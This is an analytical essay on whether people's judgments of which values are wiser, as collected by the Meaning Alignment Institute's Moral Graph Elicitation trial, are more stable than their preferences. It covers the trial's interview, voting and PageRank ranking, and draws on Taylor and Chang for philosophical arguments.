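# Are judgments about which values are wiser more stable than preferences?

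## What the claim says

Public input for AI is the practice of asking ordinary people how an AI system should behave and using their answers to shape it. Designers of these exercises can ask participants which chatbot reply they would like best, or which of two values is wiser to act on when replying. Some designers hope that answers about wisdom are more stable over time, under reflection and in discussion than answers about likes. Research on surveys, moral choices and group discussion bears on this claim about human judgment, though most of the researchers were studying other questions.

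Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked American participants what ChatGPT should consider when replying to a hypothetical message from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants to know what to do. One participant answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion, because it would be murder. A chatbot then interviewed this participant about hard choices in her own life and summed up what she paid attention to on a short card titled "Religious Adherence". Under another card from the same exercise, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT would attend to the girl's conscience and her own relationship with her faith. Participants also compared cards by judging whether a person who moved from one to the other had become wiser. Among the cards about religion, they widely favoured "Faith-anchored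 personal growth".

The participant first replies that she wants the chatbot to advise against the abortion. This is a first-order preference, meaning what a person wants or would choose in a given case. "Religious Adherence" is a value, meaning a criterion for choosing that matters to people for its own sake and not only as a means. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the difference between values and other criteria with the choice of a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. Being open is one criterion, but nobody cherishes it, whereas choosing a place that allows the intimacy the friends care about reflects a value. A judgment of relative wisdom is a person's verdict that one value is wiser than another to act on in a stated context, for example that growth is a wiser guide than adherence in answering this girl.

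A participant could give that verdict and still want the chatbot to advise against the abortion. Slogans are a further complication. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) retell the case in *Full-Stack Alignment* and point out that a phrase such as "pro-life" can express a considered position or merely membership of a camp, and the phrase alone doesn't show which.

### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" in their own way, drawing on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. This might be because A clarified what was really important about B, or because A balances B adequately with other things that matter.

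"Wiser" is narrower than "better" or "more important". The same trial included a question from a parent whose ten-year-old will not do his homework, and participants proposed values that included instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. They judged curiosity wiser than discipline where motivation was the issue, because both aim at something like a sense of achievement and curiosity achieves it more effectively. They ranked neither curiosity nor family environment above the other. Klingefjord and colleagues call a parent's move between those two a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom, because the parent has decided that something else matters.

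An earlier formulation is easier to apply. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind the trial, describes one consideration as "more comprehensive" than another, so that it is enough to consider the first rather than both. One can test a verdict against this definition by asking what the chatbot would miss if it dropped the less wise value altogether. The card for "Religious Adherence" includes attention to the consequences of not adhering to one's beliefs. A devout participant may well think that a chatbot attending to growth and conscience would overlook those consequences. By the definition, she should then reject the verdict, however attractive she finds the other card.

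Both formulations make wisdom relative to a person and a context. They also make it hard to test how long the judgments last. Suppose someone judges growth wiser in March and goes back to adherence in June. A defender of the claim could reply that she never truly held growth to be wiser, since she evidently still needed adherence. Allowing that reply would make the claim true only by definition. So the claim has to be about the verdicts people actually give when asked, including hasty and confused ones.

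### Four meanings of "stable"

The testable claim is that judgments about which values are wiser are more stable than first-order preferences. The designers' own statements are close to this claim but don't quite make it. In *OpenAI x DFT*, its report on the first trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped that values close to what really matters to people would matter "in a timeless way", and Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to tell enduring values from fleeting preferences. Both statements are about values rather than judgments of which values are wiser. A person might care about both obedience and conscience all her life but change her mind every year about which is the wiser guide for answering the girl.

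The standard way to bring people's opinions into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Many people will keep using the trained model, so answers that people would take back a week later are poor training data. If judgments about which values are wiser last longer than preferences, designers of public input have a reason to collect them despite the extra effort.

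How much of a reason depends on what "last" means, and there are at least four possibilities.

The simplest kind of stability is giving the same answer when asked the same question again, whether an hour or a year later. Researchers measure this with the switch rate, which is how often people change their answer the second time, or with the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's answers at the two times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in later sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair was hard. This rate is for first-order preferences. Klingefjord and colleagues report no second round of their wisdom questions, so their trial provides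 no comparable rate for judgments about which values are wiser.

Rewording means changing a question's phrasing while keeping its meaning, or swapping the order of the options. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one rater who gave a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 out of 100, and gave a differently phrased request for much the same thing a 0. Answers to wisdom questions could easily vary with wording too, because participants in the trial read a short story about somebody who changes values, and a different story could connect the same two cards.

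Confrontation sets a person's judgment against other judgments of her own. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes moral reasoning as adjustment among considered judgments, general principles and background theories, a view that goes back to the philosophers John Rawls and Norman Daniels. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card did this on a small scale in her interview. She accepted the card, then objected that it must not lead ChatGPT to encourage Muslims or Buddhists in their faiths, which she believes to be false. The chatbot twice asked whether she could accept the card anyway. In the end she endorsed it for fellow Christians only. It is not obvious how to score this, because she kept the value but narrowed the context in which it applies, a change that a researcher who recorded only "accepted" would miss.

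Discussion brings in other people. Its organised form is deliberation, a structured discussion among people who have received information and opposing arguments. The others may know things that the person does not. For example, someone who judged the abortion question from a distance might hear from a woman who has faced the decision. But the person may also change their mind just because the others outnumber them.

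A judgment can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable on a retest while answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. "Wiser" is easy to misread in the same way. A participant who takes it to mean "closer to what my church teaches" could repeat her verdict for years, however the question was phrased, and drop it in the first discussion where someone explains the intended meaning. Conversely, a group might talk for an afternoon and reach a verdict that answers every objection raised, but a month later half of its members, back among their friends, might return to their old answers.

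### Why an answer changes

A raw count of changed answers combines noise and reasoned changes, which should be treated differently. Noise is variation caused by inattention, mood, wording or chance, with no change of view. A reasoned change is one that the person makes for a reason and keeps. The participant who called abortion murder told the interviewer that when she thought she was pregnant in college, she would have had an abortion, but that she stopped being pro-choice as her faith matured. If a researcher had questioned her at both times, her change would have added to the switch rate, but it would be odd to call it a defect in her answers.

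Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguish changes that come from exposure and reflection from those that come from fatigue and wandering attention. When a person's answers differ, they think the kind of change should determine whether an AI system follows the earlier answer, the later one or neither. The wisdom question is also meant to allow answers to change. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a short talk on the trial, Klingefjord (2024) says people's values "productively evolve" as they meet new situations. The ideal switch rate is therefore above zero.

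The designers need something closer to reflective stability, the degree to which a judgment survives more thought, information, discussion and time. The phrase has a different meaning in AI theory. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when able to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it would only build an agent that thinks the same way in that respect. A machine whose only goal is making paperclips meets that definition even if it has never considered an argument against making them.

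People sometimes answer a question without already having a view on it. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and they argue that a bare greeting gives a person nothing to have a preference about. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a neutral reply to the question whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one rater scored at 87 and later at 54. The reply can reasonably be read as balanced or as evasive, and they suggest that the rater scored it by whichever impression came to mind first. Nobody asked the rater, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the reply's ambiguity.

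These are ratings of chatbot outputs, so they are evidence only about preferences. They give no reason to think that questions about wisdom avoid the same problem. Someone who has never considered whether conscience is a wiser guide than adherence can still click "yes", even though the trial also offered "not sure".

### Correctness and agreement

Two other claims sound like this one. The first is that judgments of relative wisdom are correct. People can hold a mistaken view for life, through any amount of argument, or talk themselves out of a sound one. The definition of "wiser" supplies no outside standard of correctness. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a gain in wisdom as a step that is justified locally, from one value to the next, with no ultimate rule behind it. If a judgment passed all four tests, that would show only that the person stands by it. The further claim that a judgment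 which survives every objection is more likely to be right needs its own defence.

Asking people whether a set of principles looks durable doesn't help much either. In *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), participants rated lists of principles for AI on several qualities, including "constancy", or being designed to stay stable across time. These ratings are about the lists, and the raters' own judgments might still shift.

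The other claim is that people agree about which values are wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute found evidence for this by combining its participants' verdicts into a moral graph, where an arrow between two values shows which one people judged wiser in a given context. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, it dropped only 2 because voters disagreed about the direction. But agreement between people doesn't show that their judgments are stable, meaning that each person would give the same answers on different occasions. These participants completed the process in 15 to 20 minutes. If they had all reversed their verdicts a month later, a second graph would have shown just as much agreement, with every arrow pointing the other way. A population could also be evenly split between adherence and conscience, with everyone keeping the same view for decades.

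## How people are asked which of two values is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues collected judgments of relative wisdom with a procedure they call Moral Graph Elicitation. A participant talks with a chatbot about one hard question, receives a card describing her value, looks over some cards from other people, and reads three short stories about somebody who moves from one value to another. After each story, she votes on whether that person became wiser. The arrows of the moral graph come entirely from these votes, but the earlier steps determine which values people compare and how those values are worded. To test whether the judgments last, a researcher could repeat only the votes or the whole procedure, including the chatbot conversation, and the two tests might well give different results.

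### The interview and the card

The participant first picks one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. Two are the questions about the abortion and the homework, and the third is about which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021. She types what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that conducts the interview, then asks about her answer.

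People usually start with a goal, a rule or a slogan, and the chatbot interviewing them has several ways to find the value behind it. In most cases it first asks what the participant pays attention to when she makes similar choices herself. If she replies with a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a story from her own life or, if none comes to mind, about someone she admires and what that person would notice. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of a participant who wants the girl to talk to her local religious leader. That is a rule, and the reason for it might be that the girl should have wise mentors. When a rule has no value behind it, the Institute reports, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant, so the finished card may have little to do with her first reply.

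The interviewer uses the answers to list "attentional policies", the criteria a person attends to when choosing. It then removes any that are merely instrumental. In the homework case, the number of days left before a test would be removed, while moments when the child's eyes light up could stay. The values card lists the remaining items under a title and a one-line description, and the participant can ask for changes until she is satisfied. In the trial, 97 percent of participants received a card.

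Klingefjord and colleagues treat the list as the important part of the card, since the model generates the title and description to fit it. In their example of honesty, one person attends to doubts about her claim that come from the limits of her methods, another looks for phrasing that nobody could misread, and a third notices whether her body feels open or constricted as she speaks. These three kinds of honesty are separate cards, but a survey that asked whether honesty is wiser than tact would lump them together. A respondent could then answer differently on two days because she had a different kind of honesty in mind. Cards should remove some of that noise, which is a reason to expect steadier answers from them than from questions about one-word values.

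On the other hand, the participant and the chatbot work out the card during the interview. In the trial, 71 percent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. This could mean that the interview uncovered something they already cared about, or that they formed a view while answering. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute had listed the danger that the chatbot would "lead the witness" towards a card that didn't represent the person's position. If a participant were interviewed again a month later and remembered a different episode from her life, she might end up with a different card even if nothing about her had changed. Klingefjord and colleagues report no second interviews, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

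Before a card enters the graph, software compares its list with those on existing cards, and GPT-4 judges whether any of the similar cards express the same value. Among other criteria, someone who follows one list must attend to exactly the same things as someone who follows the other, and the writer of either card must feel that the other fully captures what she cares about. If GPT-4 finds a match, the participant sees the existing card in place of her own and says how well it represents her. When the researchers later checked these merged cards with participants, 95 percent felt well represented by theirs. Merging helps with a retest because voters compare a fixed set of cards, which a researcher could show them again word for word.

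### The vote

Participants next see six cards, mostly written by other people, and choose those that would be wise to apply in the scenario they picked. They judge each value separately rather than comparing two. Some of the six cards come from other scenarios, and participants chose these as often (38.3 percent of the times they saw one) as cards from their own scenario (38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But the rates would also be similar if people picked whatever sounded appealing and paid little attention to the scenario. Such choices might be very repeatable without being good evidence of what is wise in a given context.

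To compare two values, GPT-4 first groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. It then takes two cards from a group and answers a series of questions: what both values were really about, what becomes clear about the old value once that is known, and how each item on the old card's list changes. For "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", its first two answers were, in short, that curiosity is the better route to achievement. One item on the discipline card was examples of discipline that might inspire the user, and the new version also allows inspiring examples from curious people.

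GPT-4 turns this reasoning into a story about a fictional person who used to follow the old value and now follows the new one. Each participant reads three such stories, which the software picks because they are close to her own card. She sees the two cards and the context, a short phrase such as "when advising someone in distress". She is then asked whether the person became wiser, and can answer yes, no or not sure.

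Klingefjord and colleagues use stories because their sense of "wiser" is hard to apply without help. The story is supposed to show a gain in wisdom, not just a change of interest. They concede that voters may still not use "wiser" as intended, and that a convincing story might sway them.

The format also makes the question less about the participant's own life. In the design that the Meaning Alignment Institute published before the trial, people would decide whether another value was more comprehensive than the one they had just described. In the trial, they judged a fictional person instead. A participant can agree that a parent in a story gained by moving from discipline to curiosity and still run her own household by discipline. If she gave the same verdict a year later, that would show only that her judgment about the story was stable.

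A "no" is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the person in the story became less wise, or only that he took up a different concern. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial describes four possible answers (wiser, less wise, an unrelated or parallel concern, unsure), but the later paper lists only three. With only three answers, a participant could say "no" in March because the two values seemed unrelated and "no" again in June because she thought the change was for the worse. Her switch rate would be zero even though she had changed her mind.

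### From votes to a ranking

In the paper, an arrow connects two values if a majority of voters agree that one is wiser than the other in that context. The first report describes a stricter rule, which threw out an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were spread widely over the four options. This difference may partly explain why the paper's graph has 100 arrows when the first report had only 71 candidates.

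Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values in each context using PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. PageRank treats a link to a page as a vote for it, and votes from highly ranked pages count for more. In a moral graph, the arrows take the place of links.

An example shows how this differs from counting votes. The real graph contains a chain of values about advising a user facing a decision. Participants thought it wiser to help the user explore options than to list viewpoints, and wiser still to help the user think critically about the viewpoints. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight of ten people vote yes on the move from listing to exploring, four of five vote yes on the move from exploring to thinking critically, and nobody compares listing with thinking critically.

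Both moves have a majority, so both get an arrow. In a simple version of PageRank, every value starts with 1 point and passes on the customary 85 percent of its total along its outgoing arrow, or splits that amount if it has several. Listing viewpoints has no incoming arrow and stays at 1. Exploring options gets 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85. Thinking critically gets 1 + 0.85 × 1.85, or about 2.57.

| Value | "Yes" votes | PageRank score |
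|---|---|---|
| Listing viewpoints | 0 | 1.00 |
| Exploring options | 8 | 1.85 |
| Thinking critically | 4 | 2.57 |

Thinking critically wins, even though exploring options has twice as many votes. The eight people who preferred exploring to listing indirectly helped the winner, which some of them may never have seen.

If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers, the Meaning Alignment Institute argues that Alice has in effect said Betty is wise about this matter, so it seems reasonable to let Betty's opinion of Carla's value count for Alice too. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, and then following the referrals.

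The argument is weaker for the trial than for the original design. In the original design, Betty would have compared Carla's value with her own, on which she has some authority. In the trial, whoever received the story voted on those two cards, and Betty may not have been among them. A person could also accept each step and still reject the direct comparison, just as someone may accept each of two small price rises but not their sum. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption that such judgments chain together seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

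Indirect votes also make it harder to infer from a stable ranking that people's judgments are stable. If two of the four voters who favoured thinking critically said no a month later, only two of the fifteen votes would have changed, but that arrow would disappear, thinking critically would drop to 1 point, and exploring options would win. Yet two of the eight who favoured exploring could change their votes with no effect, because six to four is still a majority. And if one person switched from yes to no while another switched from no to yes, neither change would show in the graph.

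The real numbers were not much larger than those in the example. Five hundred people with three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes. Even if every vote went to a pair that received an arrow, the 100 arrows would average only 15 votes each. With so few votes, moderate noise in individual answers could change a good part of the graph wherever majorities were narrow.

### What the trial measured

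The 500 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The graph contained one small cycle, a set of arrows that leads back to where it starts. A cycle would arise, for example, if people judged curiosity wiser than discipline, a healthy family environment wiser than curiosity, and discipline wiser than a healthy family environment. Before the trial, the Institute had hoped that cycles would be rare and would reveal conflicts in which each group was protecting its own interests. Klingefjord and colleagues left this cycle's arrows out when they ranked the values.

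The small number of cycles shows that different people's verdicts were largely consistent with one another at one time, which is some evidence that participants weren't clicking at random. But GPT-4 chose the pairs and wrote each story so that the move looked like progress, which would tend to push votes in the same direction. Cycles also had limited opportunity to form, because the arrows covered less than 3 percent of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85 values. These results don't show whether any one participant would vote the same way again.

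About 4 percent of the time, the researchers found no value that both sides could accept as wiser, and they left the graph without a recommendation at that point. This low figure means only that people seldom disagreed in a way the method couldn't resolve.

Most participants (89.1 percent) felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how ideological each person's first reply was, and found that those whose replies were more ideological were just as likely as the others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, people also said their cards were closer to what they cared about than their first replies were. This is relevant to the claim because each person was comparing a value with something near a first-order preference. If people regard the card as the better statement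 of their view, they may be more inclined to stand by it later. But feeling well represented after a quarter of an hour does not show that people will stand by an answer, and they were comparing the card with their first reply, not judging one value wiser than another.

In the result closest to a test of reflection, the researchers showed participants their own value in the final graph, with one neighbouring value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether their value's position was fair. Eighty-nine percent said it was. An appendix to the paper makes the stronger claim that 89 percent of people with a "less wise" value, when asked, endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix refers back to the passage about fairness, so both descriptions seem to be of the same result, but they differ in meaning, because a person can find it fair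 that her value lost a vote and still think the voters were wrong.

Even on the weaker description, participants had learned the unwelcome fact that others ranked another value above theirs, and most did not object. This is slight evidence that people can accept such verdicts on reflection. It would be stronger if participants had first voted on the same two cards, because the researchers could then have checked whether they kept their earlier verdict. Instead, the question tested their reaction to other people's judgments. Some may have agreed out of politeness, or because the procedure seemed reasonable and they had no strong view about the two cards.

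Klingefjord and colleagues also tracked how the ranking changed as votes came in. In the 60 conversations where the participant said she had had or considered an abortion, the value described most often was "Informed Autonomy", at 22 percent. As the researchers added more participants' votes, this value rose towards the top by PageRank but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The researchers see this as people with relevant experience gaining influence without anyone having to appoint experts. It also shows that the graph can change a good deal as new people join, even if every earlier participant's judgments stay the same.

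The paper does not mention asking the wisdom questions again, in either the main text or the appendices. The researchers also ran two comparison exercises, each with 300 people, on Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements. One exercise opened with the first 25 replies from the abortion interviews. Its participants voted on raw opinions about how ChatGPT should answer the girl, while people in the main trial voted on which values were wiser. Participants rated the moral graph process higher than Polis on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant, such as whether they trusted it. If the researchers had asked both groups to vote on the same items again a month later, they could have compared how stable the two kinds of answer were on one topic. Repeating three votes takes a few minutes, so the effort was hardly an obstacle.

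OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) hints at why this would have been worth doing. OpenAI paid for the trial as one of ten projects on public input, and its summary reports that many of the teams found public opinion changing often, even from day to day. It recommends a process thorough enough to capture "hard-to-change and perhaps more fundamental values". However, the summary gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the moral graph team saw such changes. It also isn't clear that individuals changed their minds, because having different participants on different days would also shift the totals.

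### Since the first trial

In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a larger graph, with participants from around the world and 100 scenarios instead of three. It estimated that recruiting people and running the model would cost $50,000. According to the 2024 paper, the team was using a new, larger graph to train a model. A larger graph would help show whether the method works outside the United States, which the first trial couldn't because all its participants were American.

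Later work relied more on AI-generated material than on new participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, describes a large "synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress. A proposed graph about housing policy in San Francisco, which would have involved the public, had not yet been funded. In *Wise AI*, a grant description, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data, train a model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the result. The grant's final report contains no findings.

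This line of work also produced a model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), which the Meaning Alignment Institute made by training a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on synthetic conversations. To produce the conversations, a language model reasoned about a user's situation and picked out what would be important to attend to. The training data thus uses the idea of attentional policies, but no member of the public had to judge which of two values was wiser. The Institute published no paper with the model. Even if people liked its answers for years, that would be evidence about their preferences between chatbots, not about their judgments of which values are wiser.

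In 2025 Edelman and colleagues still used the original trial as their example of Moral Graph Elicitation. They described the wider family of approaches it belongs to as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. A list of posts by the Meaning Alignment Institute that runs to February 2026 includes no title about a second trial. A limited search found no later trial of the method with human participants in any country, and no study that asked the same people twice which values are wiser. The search was too narrow to rule out such work by another group.

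## Reasons to expect wisdom judgments to last, and reasons to doubt it

Without a retest of the trial's votes, the case for the claim rests on argument. The main argument starts from the definition of "wiser" that Klingefjord and colleagues based on Taylor and Chang. If moving to a wiser value corrects a person's mistake or adds something she had left out, she should seldom want to move back. But Taylor and Chang were writing about what makes a judgment reasonable, and neither predicts how long people will stand by one, so a defender of the claim has to argue separately that such judgments last.

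### Moves that only go one way

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), Taylor argues that reason can settle some moral disagreements. People who deny this usually ask for a criterion, meaning a consideration that both sides must accept and that is enough to show who is right, but deep disagreements rarely come with one. Taylor thinks we can often compare two outlooks without one, by examining the move from one outlook to the other. Sometimes we can tell a convincing story in which the move is a gain in understanding, but we can't tell an equally convincing story about the move back.

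His clearest example comes from physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked in vain for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Theories of inertia solved this problem by treating continued motion as needing no push. They also explained why the Aristotelians had been stuck, whereas the Aristotelians had no matching account of inertia.

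Taylor thinks some moral changes work in a similar way. In the eighteenth century, people accepted gruesome public executions that would horrify their descendants. Taylor argues that they knew pain was bad but also believed a terrible crime upset a cosmic order that only a terrible punishment could restore. As belief in that order faded, the badness of pain came to count for more. The new judgment is only as durable as the change in background beliefs behind it. A participant who thinks growth is a wiser guide than adherence for answering the Christian girl may likewise be relying on a view about religious authority. If that view changed, the participant could reverse the verdict without being careless or confused.

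Taylor's example of Pete is more personal and closer to the trial's stories. Pete screamed at his parents, lorded it over his younger siblings and felt constantly cheated. He had a confused, largely unconscious belief that he was owed more because he was the eldest, and he rejected it once he saw what he had been assuming. According to Taylor, Pete can be confident that he has grown morally, without first measuring his old and new outlooks against an independent standard, because he knows that the change came from clearing up a confusion.

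It is fairly natural to expect judgments about which values are wiser to change rarely and for reasons, while preferences come and go. Suppose a mother gives up discipline for curiosity because she realises that she had been confusing obedience with learning. To go back, she would have to believe the confusion again, which is hard once she has recognised it, or find a new reason to think she hadn't been confused. A preference can change without any such reason. Taylor's example is wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, a wish that can go away without anyone having made a mistake.

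This argument works well for people like Pete when they are thinking clearly, but it is weaker as a prediction of what people will click. After a tense week at home, Pete might feel cheated again and defend his old outlook to a researcher. Taylor would presumably call this a relapse, but it would still count towards the switch rate. People can also be wrong about having removed an error. The participant who told the interviewer that she stopped being pro-choice as her faith matured could describe her change as a gain in clarity, but so could someone who had moved the other way. Taylor's argument requires one of these accounts to be less convincing than the other, and it isn't obvious that most people would agree on which when the issue is abortion.

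Taylor concludes only that a successful argument shows the new outlook is better than the old one, whatever else turns out to be true. The person may later adopt a third outlook that improves on both. So the mother could replace curiosity with another value next year and still think that curiosity was wiser than discipline. If Taylor is right, judgments about which of two values is wiser should last longer than views about which value is best overall. A study that tracked only people's favourite values would miss this.

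### People who have not made the move

Taylor admits that his personal examples are all about changes within one person. He extends them to conversation by imagining a social worker who suggests to Pete that he has been acting on a belief he would never defend. The suggestion works only if Pete recognises the belief in himself. In such cases, Taylor says, making the change is the same thing as coming to recognise the error.

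Most voters in a moral graph exercise need not have experienced the change in values they are judging. Klingefjord and colleagues say that their participants could evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". They suggest that later versions might replace the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations. Even then, voters would be judging somebody else's change.

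A "yes" vote on the move from discipline to curiosity could therefore come from three sorts of people. Taylor's argument supports a prediction that a parent who has made the move will stand by the verdict. A parent who has always favoured curiosity never had the confusion the story describes, so she may only be approving of her own approach. A parent who still relies on discipline may find the story persuasive at the time but soon forget it. Taylor's argument has little bearing on these last two. A researcher could ask voters whether they have ever made a similar change.

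As with the definition of "wiser", a defender could explain away any reversal, this time by saying that the original move removed no real error. To keep the prediction testable, researchers would have to sort the verdicts before the retest. They could ask each voter, when she first gives her verdict, what mistake the person in the story had been making, and record whether she names one. Then they could check whether voters who named a mistake kept their verdicts more often than voters who didn't.

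Even a genuine gain can involve losses that make people want to return to their old values. Taylor argues that learning to see one's own society as one among many gives a truer understanding of human life, but he grants that people may end up unhappier and lose something valuable. Someone who moves from adherence to growth may similarly miss the certainty she had. She can want the old value back without thinking the move was a mistake, but she can't express both feelings in a vote with three possible answers.

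### Values that take in other values

The part of the definition about balancing values comes from Chang. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a value that shows when to put honesty before tact.

Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, asks how people can weigh considerations that seem to have nothing in common. A philosophy department can compare an original candidate with a historically sensitive one because both qualities are part of philosophical talent, and the idea of talent determines how much each should count. Chang proposes that nearly all sensible judgments that one thing is better than another "all things considered" similarly depend on a more comprehensive value, even if it has no name, that includes the competing considerations and sets their weight. She compares this value to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines where the pieces go.

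She argues that the considerations can't determine their own weights, partly because the weights vary with circumstances. The low price of a grilled cheese sandwich matters more relative to the healthiness of broccoli when a diner has only twenty dollars. A more comprehensive value could explain why its weight changes.

Chang's view gives a separate reason to expect wisdom judgments to last. Someone torn between honesty and tact may favour honesty on Monday, after hearing about a lie, and tact on Tuesday, after seeing a friend hurt. If she comes to understand how the two fit together, such events should move her less. And to return to favouring honesty alone, she would have to ignore tact, which she already knows matters.

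But Chang is explaining what makes a judgment correct, and people can reach a correct judgment without thinking about what makes it correct. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* (2004), she says that a person might resolve a conflict rationally by relying on authority, without thinking about any comprehensive value. A participant who judges growth wiser because her pastor does might be right by Chang's standards and still change her mind if she gets a new pastor who disagrees.

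Grasping a comprehensive value doesn't fix the answer either. Chang says that two members of the hiring committee can agree that philosophical talent is what matters and still disagree about how much originality counts. One person could also change her mind about this a month later. Chang adds that nameless values tend to be especially indeterminate, and that the facts leave people, in some sense, a choice about which situation they are in. A participant might treat the girl's message as a question about faith in March and about health in June, and give different verdicts without being wrong either time. The context attached to each vote, such as "when advising someone in distress", limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

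Chang takes seriously the worry that some comprehensive values are "Frankenstein" values, stitched together from unrelated parts. She imagines someone having to rank a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi by usefulness, mathematical beauty and taste. Any weights the person chose would be arbitrary, whereas with a genuine value, a person can get the weights wrong. This distinction is useful for checking a card meant to balance honesty with tact. If a voter can't say what would count as applying the card badly, her approval gives little reason to expect consistent judgments later.

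The philosopher James Okapal doubts Chang's underlying theory. Chang imagines God comparing one job candidate's technical skill with another's relaxed teaching style, without knowing any of the circumstances. She says even God couldn't do it, because there is no fact about how the two values compare apart from the circumstances. Okapal replies that this reason restates her conclusion. He is sympathetic to the view that people balance principles by an act of judgment, with no higher value to guide them. If he is right, people's judgments might still be stable, but Chang's theory would no longer explain why.

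Sometimes neither of two values may be wiser. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* describes hard choices, such as whether to become a physician or an architect, where neither option is better but they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". If values can be on a par too, some wisdom questions have no correct answer. "Not sure" doesn't quite capture this, because a voter could be sure that neither value is wiser.

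Yet people might hold on to their answers even then. In a talk reported in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said that people can resolve a hard choice by committing to an option, which makes that option better for them. For example, someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, though he had been on a par with Tom and Dick. A parent might commit to curiosity over discipline in the same way, and her verdict could last for decades even if she had found nothing wrong with discipline. Her neighbour's commitment to discipline could last just as long.

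### Judging from a distance

The psychological argument for the claim is that a person's mood, or the last thing she heard, might affect her judgments of wisdom less than her preferences. Someone who says which chatbot reply she likes is reacting to something in front of her, while someone who votes on a story is judging another person's values and usually has nothing at stake.

The most relevant experiments are in *Flexibility Now, Consistency Later* (Ledgerwood, Trope and Chaiken, 2010), which builds on the theory that people picture near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. In four studies, people evaluated issues while thinking either concretely, for example because a policy would take effect soon, or abstractly. People who were thinking concretely shifted towards a stranger's views, while those who were thinking abstractly were less influenced by the stranger and gave answers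 more consistent with the ideological values they had reported earlier.

This supports one link in the argument but does not establish the claim. Participants evaluated issues such as policies, which is closer to stating a first-order preference than to judging which of two values is wiser, so the results suggest that distance can steady preferences too. If a study asked participants to judge a stranger's values and make their own choices, and the wisdom judgments were more stable, distance alone might explain the difference. Resisting a stranger's influence on one occasion also doesn't show that someone would give the same answer a year later.

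The consistency that Ledgerwood and colleagues found came from participants relying on their ideology. Moral Graph Elicitation is meant to get past slogans, so its designers are not hoping for verdicts that last because they match a person's political camp. The stories may also reduce the distance, since they replace an abstract comparison with a particular person in a particular situation.

### Stability without wisdom

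People may call a change an improvement simply because it led to where they are now. Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From Chump to Champ*, found that people tend to rate their past selves below their present selves. In one study, people rated themselves at two times and also looked back on how they had changed. They believed they had improved, although their ratings from the two times showed no improvement. Wilson and Ross suggest that people criticise their past selves to feel good about their present ones.

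These were ratings of personal qualities, but the same tendency could easily affect judgments about values. A mother who moved from discipline to curiosity would call herself wiser, as would one who moved the other way. Her verdict would hold until her outlook changed, then reverse. Voters in the trial judged fictional people, so the bias would have to work indirectly, for example by making a voter approve of characters who end up agreeing with her. That is plausible because the software chose stories close to each voter's own card.

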